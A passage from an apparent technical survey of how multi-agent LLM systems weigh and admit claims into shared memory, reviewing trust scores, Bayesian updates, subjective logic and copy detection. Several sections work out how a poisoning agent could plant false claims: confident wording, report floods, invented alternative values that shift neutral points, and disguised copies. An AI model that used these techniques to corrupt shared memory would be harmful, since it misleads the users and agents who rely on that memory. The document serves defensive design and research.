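A builder who knows a and b can correct the score with p = (q − b)/(1 − a − b), which turns 0.865 back into 0.95. The division magnifies any error in q, by a factor of 1.4 for the example verifier and 17 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the correction is nearly useless. The correction also assumes that b is the same for every agent, but a verifier that responds to confident wording, like the estimator in Singh's test, will pass more of a poisoning agent's falsehoods than of an honest agent's mistakes.

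### Credibility Scoring: sharing a team's reward

Sometimes the system can check only a joint result, such as an answer that five agents produced together. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, divide the credit or blame among the agents. A judge gives the team's answer a reward between −1 and 1, and every agent gets a contribution score for its influence on that answer. The update rule is

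new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

where η sets the speed of learning. All agents start at a default such as 0.5. When agents answer without communicating, the system can calculate contributions as Shapley values, which average how much the reward changes when an agent's answer joins each possible subset of the others. When agents communicate, a language model reads the conversation and estimates the contributions.

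The paper's worked examples don't follow this equation. In one, the team fails and two agents with zero contribution gain 2%, although the equation would leave their scores unchanged. The numbers in both examples fit a rule with η = 0.1 that first subtracts the average contribution (0.2 in a team of five) from each agent's contribution. Under that rule, an agent with twice the average contribution to a failure loses 2%, so halving its score takes about 35 such failures in a row. By contrast, a beta score falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after two refutations. Slow updates make sense when blame is uncertain, but a refuted claim in a shared memory usually has one identifiable writer, though blame is harder to assign if that writer only relayed the claim.

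The main experiments used teams of two honest agents and three instructed to introduce subtle errors. The agents ran on small models, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 team from 65% to 75.5%. A Llama 3.2 team that passed messages along a chain gained 20 points and reached 43%. But a Mistral team using the scores lost 7 points on open-ended research questions. In a test on multiple-choice mathematics and statistics, accuracy with the scores stayed within two points of 31% for teams with one to four adversaries. Methods without the scores never exceeded 24%.

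Simple majority voting did better than Credibility Scoring on GSM8K, even with adversaries in the majority. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to errors in judging contributions to mathematical reasoning. Some adversaries also switched to the correct answer during discussion, which helped the majority vote, though a determined attacker would presumably be less likely to switch.

The results depended heavily on the judge's quality. Replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 cut the Qwen2.5 team's accuracy on GSM8K by 54%. The weaker judge sometimes returned only two contribution scores for a team of five. On programming problems, even GPT-4o mini often rewarded incorrect code. The team solved at most 16% of a 50-problem sample, whereas a single agent had solved 32% before any discussion. These failures illustrate the verifier problem, in which wrong rewards produce wrong scores that give bad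 agents more influence over later answers.

### Σ-Mem: reliability by task

A single trust score per agent can hide large differences between subjects. In the training data for Σ-Mem, the model Gemma-3-4B answered 81% of mathematics problems correctly but only 12.8% of questions about a text. For Phi-4-mini the figures were 61.9% and 83.7%.

Σ-Mem represents each task as a vector φ of length 1, so that similar tasks point in similar directions. It keeps a matrix M for every agent, and after each checked answer it applies

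M ← γM + ηcφφᵀ

where c is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. To estimate the agent's reliability on a new task ψ, it calculates ψᵀMψ. A past outcome then counts in proportion to (φ·ψ)², the square of the similarity between the tasks. At a similarity of 0.9 it keeps 81% of its weight, and at 0.2 only 4%.

A second matrix records which agents tend to be right or wrong together. After each task, Σ-Mem subtracts the group's average result from each agent's result and multiplies the differences pair by pair. If two of three agents are wrong, their differences are both −2/3, and the product, 4/9, strengthens the link between them. If all three are wrong, perhaps because the same falsehood deceived them, every difference is zero and the task adds no evidence to the matrix.

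Feng and colleagues tested how the system performs when agents' reliability changes. They started with 2,685 tasks, selected those that the strongest agent got right and another got wrong, and swapped the two agents' answers in a set share of these. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The central model is Qwen3.5-9B, and the beta score uses γ = 0.9 and a single score per agent.

| Method | No swaps | 50% swapped | 70% swapped | 90% swapped |
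|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central model without a reliability record | 66.5 | 68.9 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Central model with Σ-Mem | 71.8 | 66.0 | 71.4 | 77.0 |
| Agent with the highest beta score | 51.4 | 58.2 | 67.3 | 75.2 |
| Best single agent, chosen in hindsight | 55.7 | 62.9 | 69.7 | 75.8 |

The beta score did worst when each agent had its own speciality, and nearly matched Σ-Mem when one agent was best at almost everything. It never beat the best single agent, probably because it reflected only about ten outcomes, so a few chance results could change which agent it ranked highest.

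When half the answers were swapped, Σ-Mem made four of the five central models less accurate than they were without it. Feng and colleagues argue that this is not a failure, since the memory accurately reflects an ambiguous history. The effect is still harmful for users, however, because a reliability record that is no longer informative can override a model that would have judged the answers well by itself.

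On six benchmarks from other subjects, weighting votes by Σ-Mem's scores gave about 60.9% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for a simple majority vote. Accuracy rose as the system received feedback on more of its answers, but that feedback came from answer keys, which a shared memory doesn't have.

A shared memory can get some of the same benefit by keeping r and s separately for each subject. Suppose an agent has 18 confirmed and 2 refuted claims about configuration, and 1 confirmed and 3 refuted claims about costs. Its overall score is 20/26 = 0.769, but its separate scores are 0.864 for configuration and 0.333 for costs. However, each subject has fewer outcomes, so the separate scores take longer to become informative.

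### Epistemic Context Learning: a written profile

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the numerical score with a profile written by a language model. The model first reads how its peers answered earlier questions and describes how reliable they are. It then receives the new question, the peers' answers and the profile, but not the raw history. Because the model writes the profile before it sees the new answers, their persuasiveness can't influence its assessment of the peers.

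The model writes the profile from scratch using a fixed number of past rounds, so there is no update rule in the usual sense. The history contains the peers' answers but doesn't mark which were correct, so the model has to verify them itself. Zhou and colleagues also trained some of the smaller models by rewarding them for naming the reliable peer.

The main tests used four peers and five past rounds. In the adversarial version, one peer was always right and the other three gave deceptive answers. On 90 general-knowledge questions, the small model Qwen 3-4B scored 70% when it was given the peers' answers without their history, and 82.2% with a profile that named the most reliable peer. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 90% to 100% on a set of 40 science questions, a gain of only four answers. When the peers were ordinary, cooperative models, the same kind of profile lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score on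 the science questions from 92.5% to 85%.

A test called Flip measured the harm from misplaced trust by having the peer with the good record give a wrong answer and a peer with a bad record give the right one. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40%. In earlier experiments with two peers, small models that read the history and the new answers together lost far less accuracy under Flip, and some improved slightly. They had largely ignored the history, so a peer's good record helped them little and was less likely to mislead them.

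In a shared memory, the Flip case occurs when someone takes over an agent's account or a reliable agent repeats a bad source. A trust score can't detect either until some of the new claims fail a check, so a good record should never exempt an agent's claims from checking.

### Scoring rules in released software

Two published specifications show how developers handle trust scores outside research. ALMA's *Veritas Trust Layer* documents an agent memory product that ranks memories partly by their writer's trust score. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes a standard format for exchanging such scores between organisations. The proposal, AGTP-TRUST, is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit and that expires after six months. Its "trust tiers" describe how well an agent's identity has been verified, so they are not epistemic tiers.

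| | ALMA | Hood |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Sessions, actions, violations and five ratings of conduct | Identity, attestation, past behaviour, reputation among peers, compliance |
| New agent | "Moderate", from 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Ageing | The score decays while the agent is inactive | The reader rejects a score that is too old for the operation |
| Formula | Not given | Left to each issuer |
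| Published test | 127 software tests, all passing | None |

ALMA's tests cover the trust scoring and verification modules, but its documentation includes no measurement of whether agents with higher scores write more accurate memories. AGTP-TRUST doesn't specify a formula, so there is no score to test yet.

ALMA and AGTP-TRUST both rely heavily on conduct. ALMA rates whether an agent verifies facts before asserting them, admits failures and expresses uncertainty, while AGTP-TRUST's behavioural history includes exceeded budgets and attempts to act outside an agent's permissions. These are worth recording, but a poisoning agent could follow every rule and still write a false claim, such as that billing uses MongoDB. When an agent retrieves memories, ALMA checks them and marks them as verified, uncertain, contradicted or unverifiable. Its documentation doesn't describe using these results to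 update the writer's trust score, a step that would make the score a measure of accuracy.

ALMA is inconsistent about how trust decays. It gives trust a half-life of 30 days but says that an agent not validated for 60 days keeps about 50% of its peak trust. A 30-day half-life would leave 25%. An agent that peaked at 0.9 would therefore have either 0.225 or about 0.45, both below the 0.5 at which a new agent starts. It is better to shrink the counts of confirmed and refuted claims than the score itself, because the score then moves over time towards 0.5. For example, reducing 18 confirmed and 2 refuted claims to a quarter leaves 4.5 and 0.5, which gives a score of (4.5 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 0.786.

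AGTP-TRUST is more useful as a format for sharing scores. It requires a timestamp on every score and a signature that covers both, so nobody can present an old score as new. It recommends age limits from 24 hours for reading data to 30 seconds for a purchase. An issuer can also publish the components of a score, but these may not be enough to reproduce it. In Hood's example, the four available components average 0.825 and the overall score is 0.78, with no explanation of the weights. A builder could add a beta score as a custom component, but every component has to be a number between 0 and 1. This rules out including the counts r and s, so a reader couldn't tell the newcomer's 0.75 from the veteran's.

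## Turning tier, trust score and stated confidence into one weight

Each claim about the billing database now comes with an epistemic tier, a trust score for its writer and the writer's stated certainty. To rank claims or settle a conflict between them, software must combine these into a single number, the belief weight. The formula matters because some formulas let a high value for one input make up for a low value for another, and a poisoning agent fully controls how certain its wording sounds.

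### Multiplying, averaging and taking the minimum

A builder first has to turn the tiers into numbers, which past checks can supply. For example, if auditors confirmed 46 of 50 observed claims, the beta formula gives that tier a value of (46 + 1)/(50 + 2) = 0.90. The table uses illustrative values of 0.9 for observed claims, 0.7 for reported ones and 0.2 for unsupported ones.

| Claim | Tier | Trust score | Stated confidence | Product | Average | Minimum |
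|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Billing uses PostgreSQL" (observed, accurate agent) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| "I think billing uses PostgreSQL" (observed, same agent) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| "The wiki says billing uses MongoDB" (reported, average agent) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "Confirmed: billing has migrated to MongoDB" (unsupported, poisoning agent) | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

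Averaging does worst, giving the poisoning agent's claim 0.64, almost as much as the accurate agent's hedged observation. With hedged wording, the same claim would have got only 0.40. A builder could leave wording out of the average, but a good record would still make up for missing evidence. An agent with a trust score of 0.95 could get 0.575 for an unsupported claim. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) found a related problem in search rankings that add a provenance score to a similarity score, where any provenance weight large enough to stop an attacker also shut out all untrusted content.

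Multiplying the three inputs keeps the poisoning agent's claim at the bottom. But it gives the wiki claim a weight of 0.34 even though each of its inputs is 0.70, and every added factor lowers all the weights further. The product is a probability only if the inputs are probabilities of independent conditions that must all hold. Tier and trust score aren't independent, because writing mostly observations tends to improve an agent's record. The product is therefore better suited to ranking claims than to estimating whether they are true.

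The minimum is a one-way rule like the one for tiers, so confident wording can't raise a claim's weight above what its tier and its writer's record allow. But it discards information, since an unsupported claim gets a weight of 0.2 whether its writer's trust score is 0.95 or 0.3.

### Discounting: distrust as uncertainty

A weight of 0.2 for the MongoDB claim could mean that the claim is probably false, or that it tells the reader very little. *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (Jøsang, 2001) describes subjective logic, a form of probability theory that separates these two meanings. It represents an opinion with four numbers: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and a base rate a. The first three add up to 1. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) defines the base rate as the probability that the statement is true before any evidence arrives. The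 expected probability is b + a × u.

An agent's record of checks converts directly into an opinion about the agent:

- belief = confirmed/(confirmed + refuted + 2)
- disbelief = refuted/(confirmed + refuted + 2)
- uncertainty = 2/(confirmed + refuted + 2)

For the agent with 18 confirmed and 2 refuted claims, this gives (0.82, 0.09, 0.09). With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability is 0.864, the same as the agent's beta score.

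Discounting applies the reader's opinion of a source to what the source says. Let t be the reader's belief that the source is reliable. The reader's opinion of the claim is then

- belief = t × the source's belief
- disbelief = t × the source's disbelief
- uncertainty = whatever remains up to 1

Suppose an agent with 1 confirmed and 9 refuted claims writes that billing uses MongoDB, with the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1). Then t = 1/12, and the discounted opinion is (0.075, 0, 0.925). The agent's record has turned almost all of its stated belief into uncertainty and none of it into disbelief. Jøsang says distrust can be interpreted in other ways, but this interpretation suits shared memory well, because we can't infer which database is right from the fact that a source is often wrong about databases.

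Discounting also separates two agents that had the same beta score of 0.75. The newcomer with 2 confirmed claims has t = 0.5, while the veteran with 74 confirmed and 24 refuted has t = 0.74. The veteran's claims count for more despite its many more mistakes, because the newcomer's record is too short to be strong evidence of reliability.

Jøsang illustrates the method with a judge who hears three witnesses give the same testimony, each with the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1). The judge trusts one of them, distrusts another and knows little about the third.

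| Witness | Judge's opinion of the witness | Judge's opinion after discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | (0.81, 0, 0.19) |
| Distrusted | (0, 0.9, 0.1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Largely unknown | (0.1, 0, 0.9) | (0.09, 0, 0.91) |

A second formula, the consensus operator, combines the three into (0.8135, 0, 0.1865). The distrusted witness has no effect, and the unknown one raises belief by less than half a percentage point. The formula assumes the witnesses are independent.

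A poorly chosen discounting formula can remove this protection. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues, 2013) examines a simple formula that passes a source's complete disbelief to the reader unchanged, however little the reader trusts the source. Under that formula, a poisoning agent could write "Billing definitely does not use PostgreSQL" and the reader would fully disbelieve that billing uses PostgreSQL.

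Jøsang's version also has problems, according to *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014), which proposes an alternative based on the evidence behind an opinion. For example, if t = 0.82, discounting reduces an opinion based on 9 favourable observations to the equivalent of about 4, but reduces one based on 18 to only 5.6, and the result can never exceed about 9, however much evidence there is. This matters when agents pass on opinions formed from many observations, but less when each claim rests on a single reading of a configuration file.

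### The Bayesian update in Nous

Nous, the memory system that Singh built and tested, handles conflicting reports by storing a probability for each possible value of an attribute. Its entry for the billing database might be PostgreSQL 0.9 and MongoDB 0.1. Each report has a reliability r, which here is a number between 0 and 1 and not the count of confirmed claims in the beta formula. If there are n possible values, Nous assumes that the probability of receiving the report is

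- r, if the reported value is the true one
- (1 − r)/(n − 1), if one of the other values is true

Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each value by the matching figure, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With only two values, this simplifies to

new odds = old odds × r/(1 − r)

where the odds are the probability of the reported value divided by the probability of the other one. A MongoDB report with r = 0.8 multiplies the odds of MongoDB by 4, from 1/9 to 4/9, which raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.31. A second such report would raise it to 0.64 and put MongoDB ahead.

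Nous also calculates how surprising each report is, as −log₂ of the reported value's prior probability. The first MongoDB report would score 3.3 bits. Nous saves this figure with the probabilities before and after the update, the time and the supporting text, so an auditor can trace every change of belief.

### When the update helps

Singh first tested the update on three conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long dialogues. On 385 questions, with a language model as judge, Nous scored 69.6 and a last-write-wins version, in which the newest value replaces the old one, scored 72.5. On a stricter measure based on word overlap, Nous scored 36.8 and last-write-wins scored 36.3. The Bayesian update brought no clear gain on either measure.

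Singh's explanation is that LoCoMo rarely presents conflicting reports of different reliability, and that the software gave every report the same r anyway. At a fixed r of 0.99, a single report moves any value whose probability was above about 1% into first place, so the update behaves much like last-write-wins. In a simulation without a language model, the update scored 67.1 when all reports had the same r, compared with 73.5 for last-write-wins. When r matched each source's true reliability, the update scored 100 and last-write-wins scored 74.3.

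A real system needs a way to set r. Singh had a language model estimate it from wording, giving a low value to "maybe" and "I think" and a high one to "confirmed" and "definitely". The next test used 60 invented scenarios of five types, in which people made statements, some of them false, about something that might change. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each method found the current value.

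| Type of scenario | Nous with r from wording | Language model reading all statements | Last-write-wins | Most frequent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable value with noise | 100 | 75 | 42 | 100 |
| Conflict between reliable and unreliable statements | 100 | 83 | 25 | 0 |
| Clean change | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 |
| Recent change | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Inverted confidence | 0 | 17 | 42 | 50 |

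Averaged over the first four types, Nous scored 100, last-write-wins 67 and the language model 90. The result held when Singh added hedges that the estimator's instructions didn't list, such as "last I checked". However, if Singh divided the scenarios evenly, each type had only 12, so the gap between 100 and 83 is two scenarios. Singh also wrote the first four types so that confident statements tended to be true, so the test shows what the update can do with a good signal but not how often real agents provide one.

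In the last type, the speakers hedged the true value and confidently asserted a false one. Nous failed every time and did worse than all the simpler methods. A poisoning agent would try to create this situation.

### Capping reliability by source

Since the same estimator gave confidently worded poison a score of 0.96, Singh caps its output according to the source:

r = min(provenance, content)

where provenance is a value that the system assigns to the channel and content is the estimate from wording. Singh tested this rule by simulating an attack on a belief supported by four trusted reports. The false reports came through a channel with a provenance value of 0.2. The table gives the percentage of 400 simulated runs in which the attacker succeeded.

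| Method | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-write-wins | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Majority | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Bayesian update, r from wording | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bayesian update, r = min(provenance, content) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Singh gave the attacker's channel the same provenance value as the trusted one, attack success returned to 100%. The protection therefore came from the provenance values, not from Bayes' rule. The simulation supplied the correct value for each channel. A deployed system would have to determine these values itself, and a trusted tool that repeats the false claim could also deceive it.

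Singh also tried the rule in a simple coding assistant that worked with one code repository. A false web report of a migration to MongoDB always misled a version that stored and retrieved raw text, but never misled Nous. When the web report was a true correction, Nous gave the wrong answer and the raw-text version gave the right one.

The cap limits the weight of any true report that arrives through a poor channel. Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a provenance value of 0.3, and average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Accuracy was 88% in scenarios with few conflicting reports and 21% in those with a lot of noise. In the billing example, a real migration might well be mentioned first on the wiki, and the memory would still list PostgreSQL until a better source confirmed the move. A builder who uses the cap therefore needs a quick way to get that confirmation.

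### How many false reports it takes

Nous's formula shows how much protection a cap gives. The figures below are calculations from the formula, not results Singh published. They assume two possible values, even starting odds and independent reports.

Each PostgreSQL report with r = 0.9 multiplies the odds of PostgreSQL by 9, so four reports bring them to 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1. The number of false MongoDB reports needed to overturn this depends on their reliability.

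| r of each false report | Factor in favour of MongoDB | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 22 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 44 |
| 0.51 | 1.04 | 220 |
| 0.50 | 1 | No number is enough |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | No number is enough |

Singh says that the defence holds at any volume for channels valued at 0.5 or less and fails above about 0.55. The calculation suggests that 0.55 isn't a real limit. At r = 0.54 the attacker needs 55 reports, just over the 50 in Singh's largest attack, so if the trusted reports had an r near 0.9, a bigger attack would have succeeded there too. Above 0.5, a lower r only increases the number of reports the attacker needs, and an agent can easily write 220 claims.

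The last row of the table shows a different problem. At r = 0.2, each MongoDB report multiplies the odds of MongoDB by 0.25, so the formula treats it as evidence for PostgreSQL. It also counts true reports as evidence against what they claim. If seven agents correctly write "PostgreSQL" through a channel valued at 0.2, they divide the odds of PostgreSQL by 4⁷ = 16,384, from 6,561:1 to about 0.4:1, and the memory switches to MongoDB. A poisoning agent that understood this could plant a false claim by repeatedly submitting the true one through such a channel.

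This also affects honest hedging. Singh's estimator gave hedged statements an average r of 0.23. A person who says "I think billing uses PostgreSQL" usually means PostgreSQL is more likely than not, but if MongoDB is the only alternative, the formula counts the statement as evidence for MongoDB. This may partly explain why Nous scored zero when speakers hedged the true value.

### Setting a neutral point

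A report should have no effect when r = 1/n, because the reported value and each of the others then get the same factor. The neutral point is 0.5 for two values and 0.2 for five. The simplest repair is to set a floor:

r = max(1/n, min(provenance, content))

With two values, a report valued at 0.2 now gets r = 0.5 and changes nothing, so the odds stay at 6,561 to 1 after either seven true reports or 50 false ones. Singh's paper doesn't mention a floor, but the released code may contain one. A builder who reuses the code should check for it before relying on the formula.

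Discounting is another repair. If t is the reader's trust in the channel, and the report is otherwise certain, then

r = t + (1 − t)/n

which can never fall below 1/n. With t = 0.2 and two values, r = 0.6. Seven true reports now strengthen the belief in PostgreSQL about 17 times over, as they should. But the earlier table shows that 22 false reports with r = 0.6 are enough to overturn it. Discounting fixes the direction of the evidence but gives up the protection against floods, unless t is zero or the system recognises that the reports have a common source. *PaTAS* (2025), a framework that applies subjective logic to neural networks, chooses between several formulas for combining opinions according to whether the sources are independent.

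The floor has its own weakness. Nous adds each new value that a report names to the list, which raises n. A poisoning agent could invent eight databases and raise n from 2 to 10, which would lower the neutral point to 0.1. Its channel, still valued at 0.2, would then be above neutral, and each MongoDB report would multiply the odds of MongoDB against PostgreSQL by 0.2/(0.8/9) = 2.25. Eleven such reports would overturn odds of 6,561 to 1. A builder can prevent this by giving unsupported claims exactly 1/n, recalculated at every update, or by letting only trusted writers add values.

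Forgetting needs similar care. Nous can move old beliefs gradually towards equal probabilities, although Singh's LoCoMo tests never triggered this feature. Suppose a belief keeps 99% of its distance from equality each day. After 30 days without new evidence, the probability of PostgreSQL falls from 0.9998 to 0.87, and the odds fall from 6,561 to 1 to less than 7 to 1. A single MongoDB report with r = 0.9 would then be enough to make MongoDB the more probable answer. Prompting a new check when a belief gets old is safer than letting its odds fall this far.

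### A combined formula for the billing database

The minimum, the floor and discounting can work together. The minimum limits what confident wording can achieve, the floor stops weak reports from counting backwards, and discounting brings in the writer's record:

q = max(1/n, min(tier value, stated confidence))

r = t × q + (1 − t)/n

Here t is the number of the writer's claims that were confirmed, divided by the sum of 2 and the number that were checked. The tier value of an unsupported claim is 1/n, and the result r is the belief weight. No one has tested this combination, and the table only shows its results for two possible values.

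| Claim | t | q | Belief weight r | Effect on the odds of the stated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, confident, agent with 18 confirmed and 2 refuted | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.83 | × 4.8 |
| The same claim with "I think" (stated confidence 0.25) | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| Observed, confident, newcomer with 2 confirmed | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | × 2.3 |
| Reported, confident, agent with 74 confirmed and 24 refuted | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | × 1.8 |
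| Unsupported, confident, poisoning agent with 2 confirmed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |

The weight in the second row is too low. An agent that read the configuration file has good evidence even if it writes cautiously, so a builder might set the stated confidence for "I think" at 0.6 or 0.7 instead of using the estimator's 0.25. The formula still counts some evidence twice, because the writer's record depends partly on which tiers it usually writes in. Keeping separate counts for each tier would avoid this but leave fewer checks in each count.

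Four reports like the one in the first row give PostgreSQL odds of about 526 to 1. Any number of unsupported MongoDB claims would leave those odds unchanged. But if the poisoning agent got its claims into the observed tier, eight of them would be enough to overturn the belief, even with a newcomer's record, as long as the system treated them as independent.

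## Counting agreement between agents before admitting a claim

The combined formula multiplies the odds of a value once for every report, which is correct only if the reports are independent. Three agents that write "The billing service uses MongoDB" may have discovered this separately, or they may all have read the same wiki page. A system that counts agreement before admitting a claim has to distinguish these cases.

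### The independence formula

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, describe a memory with an admission gate and propose a formula for claims that need very high confidence. If k sources support a claim with confidences c₁ to c_k, then

confidence = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) … (1 − c_k)

If sources err independently, multiplying their error probabilities gives the probability that all of them are wrong. Three sources with a confidence of 0.9 each then give a combined confidence of 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999. But if the second and third copied the first, all three are wrong whenever the first is, so the confidence is still 0.9 and the formula understates the risk of error by a factor of 100.

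Zahn and Chana checked the formula only in a simulation, where correct facts got an average confidence of 0.998 and incorrect ones 0.35. They also tested how errors in trusted sources affect their gate, which relies mainly on a source's reputation. With the gate, 98% of answers were correct when the trusted sources contained no errors, 78% when 5% of those sources had errors, and 30% when 30% did.

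Even for independent sources, the formula ignores disagreement. Ten sources that are each right only 20% of the time would give 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, however many others disagree. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) criticises an earlier method, TruthFinder, on the same grounds. The Bayesian update in Nous avoids this flaw because a report for one value counts against the others, but it also assumes independence.

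### Detecting copies by their shared errors

Truth discovery is the branch of database research that looks for true values among conflicting sources. Dong and colleagues' method, DEPEN, infers copying between sources from only the values they report. Shared errors are the best sign of copying, because a question usually has one true answer and many possible false ones, so independent sources often agree on the truth but seldom make the same mistake.

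For a pair of sources, let T be the number of true values they share, F the number of false values they share, and D the number of questions on which they differ. Rearranged as odds, the DEPEN formula is

odds of copying = α/(1 − α) × (1 + cε/(1 − ε))^T × (1 − c + cn/ε)^F × (1 − c)^D

Here α is the probability of copying before any comparison, c the share of a copier's values that it copies, ε the error rate, and n the number of possible false values per question. With α = 0.2, c = 0.8, ε = 0.2 and n = 10, a shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2 and a shared false value by 40, while a difference divides them by 5. If two agents share five claims, the probability of copying is 0.38 when all five are true and 0.95 when one is false.

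DEPEN then counts votes one source at a time. A source's vote is the product of (1 − c × probability of copying) over all the sources already counted. If three sources are almost certainly copies (probability 0.99), their votes are 1, 0.21 and 0.04, or 1.25 in total. More such copies would never raise the total above 1.27, so even 220 MongoDB claims would count for little more than one if the system had recognised them as copies.

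Finding copiers requires knowing which values are false, which in turn requires knowing who copied, so DEPEN alternates between the two. In Dong and colleagues' worked example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about all five, and two others copied a bad source with a few changes. A simple majority vote gets three employers wrong. DEPEN initially estimates a 0.87 probability that the two best sources are copying each other, because they share three values. After it provisionally decides which values are true, that estimate falls to 0.18, while the estimates for the real copying group stay at 0.97 or more. DEPEN ends up with four of the five employers right, and an extension called ACCU, which also estimates each source's accuracy, gets all five.

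ACCU combines reports much as Nous does, but first scales the logarithm of each report's factor by the source's vote. A builder could do the same with belief weights. Three MongoDB reports with a weight of 0.65 multiply the odds by 6.4 if they are independent, but by only 2.2 if they are almost certainly copies.

In a test on real data, Dong and colleagues used listings from 877 online bookstores to identify who wrote a set of computer-science books. Of the 100 books they checked against the covers, majority voting got 71% right, DEPEN 83% and ACCU 87%.

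### Why copy detection needs overlapping records

Of the roughly 385,000 pairs of bookstores, only 2,916 listed ten or more of the same books. The other pairs gave DEPEN little to compare. In simulations, the results became less accurate and less stable when the sources covered fewer questions.

A company has far fewer than 877 agents, and they are often specialised. The agent that reads code and the agent that handles deployments might share only one claim, about the billing database. At admission, nobody has yet checked whether that claim is true, so with the settings above, one agreement on it raises the probability of copying only from 0.20 to 0.27.

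Copiers can also disguise themselves. Dong and colleagues simulated groups that tried to plant a false value among 25 ordinary sources. When the group copied everything from one member, even 1,000 falsifiers failed, but six could defeat ACCU when they filled half of their other records with random values. DEPEN therefore catches careless repetition better than deliberate fake corroboration by one party with several identities.

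Unlike a list of bookstores, a shared memory can log what each agent read before it wrote. But the log doesn't show which of that material the agent relied on.

### GovMem: sending correlated agreement to review

*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) describes a more cautious system, GovMem. It groups similar observations into a candidate claim, then counts observations as one if they share a prompt, a tool, earlier context or a parent event. It also looks for counterevidence and checks where the claim applies. It then promotes the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person for review.

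Qi and colleagues tested it on 120 candidate claims from their own project's agent runs and reports. Human labellers judged 67 of them safe to promote. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Rule | Promoted | Unsafe among them | Sent to review | Safe claims promoted, of 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition alone | 120 | 53 | 0 | 67 |
| Distinct sources, with a check of scope | 105 | 39 | 5 | 66 |
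| GovMem | 31 | 1 | 83 | 30 |
| Review everything correlated | 61 | 2 | 59 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 7 | 45 | 65 |

The simple rule "review everything correlated" looks like a better choice than GovMem, which made one fewer unsafe promotion but sent 24 more claims to people and promoted 29 fewer safe ones. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem doesn't beat this rule, and suggest using GovMem where a system needs structured audit records. On the 35 candidates held back from development, 11% of GovMem's promotions were unsafe, against 3% overall, though the sample is too small to conclude much from.

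In a synthetic test, 59.7% of claims promoted on repetition alone were unsafe, compared with 4.0% of those promoted by GovMem. GovMem did much worse on outside data. Qi and colleagues selected 133 high-impact candidates from the public records of two coding agents, and human reviewers found none of them safe to promote automatically. Eleven had passed a verification check, but the supposed evidence was mostly warnings, file listings, the agent's own account of its debugging, or standard test output such as "All tests passed", which may have no bearing on the claim.

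Human review also has limits. The two reviewers gave the same label to only 78 of the 133 candidates before discussing the rest. They mostly disagreed about whether to reject a suspicious claim or keep it for further review.

### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

GovMem's tests stop at the decision to promote a claim. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, also measured what happens after a false claim enters the memory. Their Correlated Promotion Benchmark (CPB) runs six agents for six rounds with one shared memory. In each round, agents receive documents, see the memory's existing claims and propose new ones. An admission policy then chooses whether to promote a claim, request evidence for it, keep it private or abstain. Only promotion writes to the memory. At the end, a separate reader answers a question using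 only the memory.

Li and colleagues wrote every scenario as fiction, so they know which statement is true and which documents derive from which. The policies are not given the truth or the true lineage. In one scenario, two agents receive conflicting reports in the same round, one that a county board has appointed Petra Kyle and the other that it has appointed Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a register document confirms Kyle. Other scenarios give one agent a document and a copy of it, or require agents to combine facts from different rounds.

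Agents reword what they read, so the benchmark also needs a way to recognise a false claim when the wording changes. Claude Opus 5 classifies each sentence as asserting the scenario's false statement, its true one or neither. Two people independently labelled 120 sentences, and their labels matched the model's on 87% and 88% of them. The lineage of the agents' own claims is less certain because it depends on the agents declaring which earlier claims they relied on. Agents running on Qwen proposed 78 claims in the 60 basic scenarios and never declared that they relied on an earlier one.

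Eight policies each ran on 100 scenarios with four model families: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. The table shows the range across the families. False answers are given as a percentage of all scenarios, and correct answers as a percentage of the scenarios that contain a true value.

| Policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | False answers | Correct answers |
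|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything private | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32–0.47 | 0.65–0.77 |
| Majority vote | 0.11–1.00 | 0.10–0.96 | 0.34–0.45 | 0.62–0.77 |
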